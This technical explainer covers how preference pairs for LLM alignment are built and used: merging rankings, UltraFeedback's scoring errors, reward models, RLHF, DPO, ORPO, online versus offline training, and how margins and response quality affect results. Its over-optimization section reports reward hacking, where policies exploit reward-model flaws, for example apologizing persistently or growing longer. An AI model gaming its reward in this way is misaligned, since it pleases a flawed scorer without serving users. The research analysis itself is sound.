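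They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together and averaging their losses, so that each prompt contributed to a single update. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. This also required less computation, because the reward model processed each response only once and its score was reused in every comparison involving that response. Lambert points out that averaging also prevents prompts with more responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, since it has 36 pairs instead of 6.

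Another solution is to limit the number of pairs. When Cui and colleagues added other datasets to UltraFeedback for their reward model, they took at most five random pairs from each post in Stanford SHP, a collection of preferences from online communities. Rules that keep one pair per prompt avoid the problem altogether but leave most comparisons unused.

### Merging several rankings with a Borda count

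When a builder has several rankings of the same responses, from different people or from repeated runs of one AI rater, a Borda count can merge them. In a ranking of $K$ responses, the top response gets $K$ points, the next gets $K-1$, and so on down to 1. The merged order follows the total points. Here are three invented rankings of the Eiffel Tower responses:

| Response | Place in each ranking | Points |
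|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |
| B | 2, 3, 3 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The merged order is A, C, B, D, so B and C are no longer tied, and pairing the best response with the worst again gives A–D. The points contain the same information as the rank sums in Kendall's $W$, the measure of agreement from the previous section. For $m$ rankings of $n$ responses, a response whose ranks add up to $R_i$ gets $m(n+1) - R_i$ points.

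Devine merged five GPT-4 rankings of seven responses in this way, so a response could score at most 35 points. GPT-4's own responses averaged 26.8 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 15.9, which correspond to average places of about 2.6 and 4.8 out of 7. The strongest and weakest models in the pool were therefore only about two places apart on average. When two responses tied for the highest or lowest total, Devine picked one at random.

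A known weakness of the Borda count is that the winner can depend on which other responses are in the list. Suppose three of five rankings have the order A, C, B, D and the other two have C, B, D, A. Then C wins by 17 points to 14, although most of the rankings put A first. Without B and D in the list, A would have won by 8 points to 7. Counting how often each response beats each of the others would avoid this reversal, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

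### Score errors in UltraFeedback

The Zephyr paper describes the chosen response in each pair as the one with the highest mean score. But Argilla found that the released pairs relied on the overall score from GPT-4's critique, and that this score was sometimes badly wrong.

Argilla found the errors by sorting the chosen responses by score and reading the ones at the top. Some had the maximum score of 10 but a very negative critique. The company found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to the dataset's builders, and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. It then built new pairs using the average of the four aspect scores. This changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts.

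The errors can explain only a small part of that change, because even if each of the 2,000 examples belonged to a different prompt, they would affect about 3% of the dataset. The rest must come from ties for first place and from real disagreement between two scores that the same rater gave to the same response, so the choice between the two kinds of score changed far more labels than the bug did.

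Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs, using the same starting model and training recipe as Zephyr. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench against 7.34. Both differences are too small to mean much, and Zephyr's AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about one point. Perhaps choosing responses by either rating score usually yields a good one, even when the choices differ. The benchmarks may also be too coarse to detect a difference between the models.

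The errors also complicate the comparison by Cui and colleagues in the previous section, where a reward model trained on averaged aspect scores was slightly more accurate than one trained on overall scores. The comparison was already confounded because GPT-4 received all four responses together only when it gave the aspect scores. If the overall scores still contained the errors when the researchers trained on them, the errors are a second confound. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the data was corrected.

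Some doubtful labels can be found by checking whether the preferred response scores higher on at least one aspect, as it must if it has the higher average. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) checked about 36,000 UltraFeedback pairs this way and discarded those that failed. The labels of the discarded pairs must reflect either a tie or a score other than the average.

### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair doesn't record how far apart the two ratings were. In the example, A–B has a margin of 0.5 and A–D has a margin of 2.25, but both become one chosen and one rejected response. A builder can store the margin with the pair, and some training methods use it. Cui and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward model to leave a larger gap between two responses when GPT-4's scores for them were further apart.

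The pairs also don't record why one response was preferred. A beats B only because it is more truthful, but it beats C because it is more helpful and follows the instruction better, even though C is more honest. If many pairs resemble A and C, a model may learn to express less doubt, which no rater wanted. The reason is easier to infer from pairs that differ in only one respect, but the dataset doesn't mark which pairs these are.

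Kim and Lee restore some of this information. They assign each pair to the aspect with the largest gap, train a separate set of added weights for each aspect, and merge the results into one model. They also count a pair more heavily when its gap is concentrated in one aspect, which they measure by subtracting the average gap on the other three aspects from the largest gap. This gives 2 for A–B (2 minus 0) and 1 for A–D (3 minus 2), so A–B counts more even though A–D has the wider margin overall.

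Finally, a pair doesn't show whether either response is good, so scores of 9 and 7 produce the same kind of record as scores of 3 and 1. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to design preference datasets, found that pairs with higher scores trained better models than pairs with the same margin but lower scores. *DharmaOCR* dropped pairs in which both responses scored below 800 out of 1,000, because even the better response wasn't a clear example of the desired output.

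A ranked list keeps more information than a single pair, and some researchers train on whole lists, including Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*. But the order alone doesn't show that D is far behind the others. Builders who keep the ratings can make pairs or lists from them later, but nobody can recover the ratings from the pairs. Argilla could find UltraFeedback's errors and build new pairs only because Cui and colleagues had released the scores and critiques along with the responses.

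## How training uses the pairs, and when the model explores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for any response the model might write, including ones no rater has seen, so developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. DPO and ORPO train on the stored responses instead, so the model gets no feedback on text outside the dataset.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and a strength $e^{r(x,y)}$. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first one's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

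$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels is a product with one factor per pair, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum. A pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ adds

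$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

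The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one scale explains all the labels. It can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Swamy and colleagues note that the assumption isn't reasonable when a dataset pools many raters. An alternative is a preference model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. *RLHF Workflow* compares the two types, using the same data and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the preference model was right 94.7% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 86.4%. In the other categories, their accuracy differed by about two points or less. But a preference model can't score a single response on its own, and most reinforcement learning needs such a score.

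For ranked lists, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking of $K$ responses from best to worst,

$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a K-wise loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole ranking. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first ranks top with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. With only two responses, the ranking probability reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

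Splitting the ranking into three pairs, as the InstructGPT team did with its rankings, treats the comparisons as independent. In this example, that assumption gives 13% of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that both the pairwise and K-wise losses recover the right scores with enough data if the Plackett-Luce model holds, but that the K-wise loss uses the data more efficiently.

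### One step of reinforcement learning

The first section's question about why leaves turn yellow in autumn can serve as an example. Once the reward model is ready, a training step runs as follows.

1. **Sampling.** The policy writes a response, token by token. It might compare the yellow pigment to a wall showing through worn paint, which neither stored response does.
2. **Scoring.** The reward model reads the prompt and the response and returns a score, say 2.3.
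3. **KL penalty.** The training program subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the response is now 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 2.0.
4. **Update.** The program compares the result with a baseline, such as the average for other responses. If the baseline is 1.5, the response has an advantage $A$ of 0.5.

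The simplest update, called REINFORCE, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. SFT follows the same gradient, but its text comes from a dataset and its weight is always 1, so an update never pushes the text's probability down.

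PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, can reuse each sample for several updates and limits how far those updates move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became common with reasoning models, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

Exploration happens in the first step, when the policy generates a response that isn't in the dataset. The update depends on that response's score. But the score comes from a model fitted to the old comparisons, so exploring new text adds no new human judgements.

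Training can move the policy far from the starting model. *RLHF Workflow* cites a result from Bai, Jones and colleagues in which the trained policy's responses had become, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. In a 250-token response, an increase of about 10% in each token's probability is enough to produce that factor, so many small changes can make a response common even if the starting model would almost never have produced it.

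### The optimum under a KL penalty

Averaged over the policy's responses, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of the log ratio from step 3. This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

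$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose there are only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$.

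| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The third response has the highest reward but doesn't become the most probable, because it started at only 0.1. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities barely move, to 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the third response gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

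A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, so the starting model limits exploration. Real language models give almost every string a nonzero probability, so the practical limit is whether the policy ever samples it. If an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. The formula might give that answer a high probability in the optimal policy, but training can't reinforce it unless it is sampled.

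The range of responses a model tries can change during training, because an update that favours one response also makes similar ones more likely. Even so, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training on fresh samples mainly as reshaping what the model already produces. This is one reason developers begin with imitation, which can directly raise the probability of an answer the model would never have tried.

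### DPO and ORPO

DPO starts from the same optimum but reads the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z$ cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and $g(y)$ for the change in a response's log probability since training began, the loss is

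$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Each update trains the policy to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change when the policy still ranks them in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so minimizing it is different from imitating the chosen response with an extra penalty on the rejected one. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and divides that of the rejected one by ten. The loss goes down, although the model is now less likely to write the response the rater preferred.

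Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less probable when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more probable. They attribute the contrast to model size and to UltraFeedback's paired responses differing more from each other.

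When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, that probability goes to other responses, which may be good or bad. DPO can therefore move the policy towards text outside the dataset without getting any feedback on it.

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024 and Devine used to train models on Mitsu, does imitate. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) + \lambda \left[-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

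The first part is the ordinary imitation loss for the chosen response. In the second, $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens. If $p(y)$ is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second part is 0.51 before it is multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. ORPO has no KL penalty and does not compare the policy with a starting model. It keeps pulling the policy towards the exact wording of the chosen response even after the policy ranks the pair correctly.

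Some developers also add an SFT term to DPO. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) include one in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* to keep the policy from collapsing. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried adding one while training on math problems with freshly sampled responses, but it didn't help. The chosen responses hadn't lost much probability in their runs, so the term had little to correct.

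### Fresh samples against fixed data

Online training keeps scoring new responses from the policy as the policy changes, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. The two should perform equally well under the ideal conditions described in the second section, but online training performs better in most experiments.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made one of the more careful comparisons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four sets of prompts and response pairs, including the Reddit summaries and both parts of HH-RLHF. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of human raters. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on fresh samples, labelled by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used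 the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO.

The researchers compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy that has moved further has had more chance to improve. Online training was generally better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and its lead was larger in summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which makes the result more convincing. However, the judge was the model that had supplied the labels, not a person, and the policies were small even for 2024.

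They then tested several explanations by changing the offline data.

- **Variety.** They saved every pair the online run had produced, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This helped little except on one dataset of chatbot conversations, although the policy saw exactly the same text. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be perfectly fresh.
- **Quality.** They built pairs from the responses of the finished online policy, which were much better than those in the original data. The offline policy still improved only slightly on the starting model.
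- **Closeness to the starting model.** Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model.

Offline training seems to depend more on having pairs that resemble what the model currently writes than on having excellent responses. Public datasets often lack such pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compares responses stored in UltraFeedback with responses that several starting models wrote to the same 2,000 prompts. The models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons.

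Tang and colleagues also found that a policy can learn to distinguish good responses from bad ones without learning to write good ones. When used as a classifier, the offline policy ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policy ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in response quality but didn't close it.

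### When fresh samples matter most

Tajwar and colleagues studied when online training helps. They built artificial tasks in which the best response depended only on length, so they knew the true reward. In one task, the best responses were the shortest, which the starting model rarely produced. In another, the best length was the average length in the data. They kept the size of each update fixed and varied how many responses the policy sampled before training on them, from 64 to 256. With larger batches, the later updates used responses from an older version of the policy.

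Fresher samples clearly helped when the best responses were short, but made almost no difference when the best responses were of average length. They also helped on AlpacaFarm, where the reward was more realistic. Exploration is therefore most useful when the starting model samples some good responses, but not often. If it already writes good responses most of the time, fixed data may be enough.

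Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the sampled responses need to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, using a separate copy of the model to write the responses, and changed only how often that copy received the latest weights. For math, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model ranked the responses to real user prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

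| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Even the offline run used responses from the starting model, so its data was on-policy at first but became stale as the policy changed. Refreshing the data every 10 updates gained most of the benefit, and on math even every 100 updates was enough, giving an accuracy of 58.9%. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the samples were fresh. On chat, though, part of the gain may come from longer responses, which the reward model favoured. The researchers corrected for length when choosing their final models, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it.

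The advantage of fresh samples is sometimes smaller. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback's prompts. A reward model labelled two responses to each prompt. Three passes of offline DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three rounds with fresh samples instead raised it to 45.4%. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two versions scored within two points of each other, and the offline version was 1.6 points ahead on TruthfulQA.

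Kim and colleagues explain the advantage with a theory about coverage, which is how well the policy's samples represent the responses that matter for finding the optimum. With fixed data, coverage never improves. With fresh samples, the first batch moves the policy closer to the optimum, so the second batch contains more informative comparisons, and so on. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to

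$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ offline, in the worst case,} \qquad C \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ online}$$

where $C$ is larger the worse the starting model's coverage is. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data offline but only a fixed number of extra batches online. The result requires a first batch large enough to point the policy in the right direction, so it doesn't remove the limit that the starting model sets.

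The theory also assumes that every new label reflects the true preferences, but in the experiments the labels came from a reward model. The online runs had more labelled pairs too, because each round added new ones. This alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since the win rate hardly changed when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO on Reddit summaries.

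In two results from 2026, offline training did better than online training. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the starting model by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to the external reward model, whose biases the policy learns to exploit when it trains against live scores. That may explain this result, but it can't be a general rule, since Lanchantin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also used external reward models and found that online training did better.

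In the other, Yu and colleagues found that the usefulness of on-policy responses depended on how they were labelled. They sampled responses from a model that answers questions about images. When they formed pairs according to whether the final answer was right, the model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When an AI judge scored the responses against a checklist written for each question, the average rose to 82.7.

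### Over-optimization

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy's responses away from that data. The reward model will score some of the new responses too high and others too low. Training then makes the overrated responses more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the errors don't cancel out. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

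In the three-response example, suppose the third response is really worth 0, but the reward model gives it 2 because the dataset contained nothing like it. The table shows the optimum for different strengths of the KL penalty.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the third response | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
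| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | More than 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the policy improves because the second response, which the reward model scores correctly, also becomes more common. As the penalty weakens, the overrated response becomes dominant. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement throughout.

Real training runs follow the same pattern. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found it both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of many samples without any training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an AI judge scored answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. The training score climbed to 72%, but the reference score, which stood for true quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

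The feature that a reward model overrates can be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began apologizing persistently, and the training run collapsed. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses grew longer. Training on chat prompts alone also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, which the reward model's scores for chat couldn't show. Adding math problems with checked answers to the same run prevented this drop.

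Tang and colleagues directly observed the cause, which was that the preference model judging the online policy's responses became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs.

Offline training has the same problem. In the same experiments, offline policies also improved and then got worse as they moved further from the starting model. A finite set of pairs is an imperfect guide, even when there is no reward model to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the reward implied by a DPO policy's own probabilities also departs from what people want at larger KL divergences.

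### Repeated rounds of labelling

A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop limits the damage but also limits the improvement. The other remedy is to label the responses that the dataset lacks. *RLHF Workflow* sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. Train the policy on all the preference data collected so far.
2. Draw a new batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the latest models.
3. Have a rater choose the better response in each pair.
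4. Add the new pairs to the dataset and start again.

The developers of Claude and Llama 2 had used such loops with human raters. The *RLHF Workflow* team couldn't afford that, so it trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it as the rater. This saves a lot of money, but there are no new human labels, which can correct a reward model that overrates apologies. If the same reward model labels every round, it will keep overrating them, even though the responses come from the latest policy.

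Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well the loop works when the reward model does learn from new labels. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters. In each of four rounds, this larger model labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

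Over-optimization generally shrank from round to round as the small reward model came closer to the large one. Keeping all the pairs from earlier rounds, rather than only the latest ones, was by far the best way to use the data. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the safest choice, because a policy carried over from an earlier round often couldn't unlearn bad behavior from that round. But restarting also discards what the policy had learned and limits further improvement. Most versions gained little after three rounds, and all still showed some over-optimization after four.

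## Which dataset choices improve the trained model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, one at a time. UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for each aspect of quality, gave the best results. Good preference data raised scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to eight points. But UltraFeedback differs from HH-RLHF, for example, in its prompts, responses and raters, so comparing whole datasets can't show which of these mattered. Later studies, which kept the training fixed and changed one part of the dataset at a time, agree on some choices but conflict on others.

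### Rating prompts and prompt selection

*AIR* covers the widest range of choices. Every experiment trains the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 with ordinary DPO, usually on 30,000 response pairs. The responses come from that model and 16 other open models, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores them from 0 to 9.

The researchers used six benchmarks. MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use an AI judge to score answers to chat prompts. LiveBench and the Eurus suite mostly check answers to math, coding and reasoning problems automatically. The averages in the table leave out AlpacaEval 2 and put the other five on a 100-point scale.

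| How the rater scored the responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One at a time | 43.45 |
| Two at a time | 41.47 |
| Two at a time, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two at a time, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two at a time, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two at a time, with an explanation and a checklist for each prompt | 40.33 |

In every version, the rater gave each response its own score, so the table doesn't compare scoring with picking a winner. Scoring one response at a time beat the best alternative by 1.7 points. This is evidence against some of UltraFeedback's safeguards, which had GPT-4 view four responses together and justify its scores by a written standard. But *AIR* didn't test guidelines or explanations with single responses, where they might still help. The checklists may have done badly because a small model,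 Llama 3.1 8B, wrote them.

Scoring each response once at temperature 0 beat averaging five randomly sampled scores by 1.9 points. This is surprising because averaging should reduce noise. One possible reason is that averages are rarely equal, so responses that would have tied become pairs with tiny score differences.

The researchers also tested which prompts to keep. They scored five responses to each prompt and calculated the variance of the scores. Training on prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less produced better models than training on prompts with more varied scores. These models also scored 2.2 points higher on average than models trained on prompts that two AI models had rated as top quality. Low-variance prompts can still provide useful pairs. For example, scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of about 1 but include several pairs with margins of 2 or 3. The result therefore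 doesn't necessarily contradict Devine's view that a model learns little from similar responses. Prompts that included earlier turns of conversation improved results only on MT-Bench's second turn.

### How far apart the two responses should be

In *AIR*, training on pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 worked best. The average was 1.3 points higher than with a margin of 1 and 5.4 points higher than with a margin of 4 or more. In many of the pairs with the widest margins, the rejected response probably came from Phi-3 Mini. Its average score was 3.6, while 15 of the other 16 models in the pool averaged above 6. The wide-margin pairs may have done badly because a model can learn to reject Phi-3 Mini's responses by recognizing their style.

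Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) avoided this complication by using only the trained model's own responses. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models, one for each pairing.

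Training worked best when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one or scored about two standard deviations above average. The choice of rejected response also mattered. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct from a follow-up with 400 samples per prompt, where the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one. The starting model's win rate was 23.8%.

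| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4% |

Average to clearly poor responses worked about equally well as the rejected response in a pair, but the very worst response was a bad choice. This is a problem for the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst, because the worst becomes more extreme as more responses are sampled. Under this rule, the win rate was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to outliers because the two responses are so easy to distinguish that it soon has little left to learn from them.

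Their remedy is to pair the best of all the samples with the worst of just five, and performance then mostly kept improving up to 200 samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that the discrepancy makes little difference.

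Narrow margins did much more harm here than in *AIR*, perhaps because the rejected responses in these pairs were excellent. A response two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of what the model writes, so training the model to avoid it seems counterproductive whatever the margin.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, agree that pairs with narrow margins are bad for DPO but argue against discarding them. They divided UltraFeedback into three parts by margin and, starting from Llama 3 8B after SFT, trained on 5,000 pairs from each part. The wider the margins, the better the model did. They then tried a mixed method that uses DPO on most of the dataset, going from wide margins to narrow ones, but trains the model to imitate only the chosen response in the 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5.

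This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.17, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. When the researchers imitated the chosen response in every pair with a margin below 1, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.5%. With a cut-off of 1.5, it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

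Ties may explain this pattern. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest margin in the data, which suggests the pairs below it have equal scores. These pairs make up about 12% of the dataset, close to the one in nine comparisons that seem to be ties in UltraFeedback as a whole. DPO treats one of two equally good responses as worse, while imitation only requires the chosen response to be good. If so, the study shows how to use ties, and its poor results with higher cut-offs suggest keeping pairs with narrow but real preferences for DPO.

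### How good the chosen response should be

*AIR* tested quality separately from the margin by varying the score of the chosen response while keeping the mix of margins the same. The trained model's average score was 9.4 points higher when chosen responses scored 8 or 9 than when they scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 17.1 points.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different rater. Its researchers sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five tiers by reward model score, then trained the same Tülu model on pairs from different tiers. With chosen responses from the best tier, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever tier the rejected ones came from. With rejected responses from the worst tier, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen ones improved. In a further test that changed only the rejected responses,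 widening the average margin between chosen and rejected responses from 1.3 to 4.5 added just 0.8 points.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. In their simplest test, they measured a response's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the original average almost unchanged.

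A realistic test reused the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data but replaced the responses. In the original data, models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote the responses, and GPT-4o chose the best one. In the new pairs, a small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one wrote every rejected response, with no rater. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
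|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

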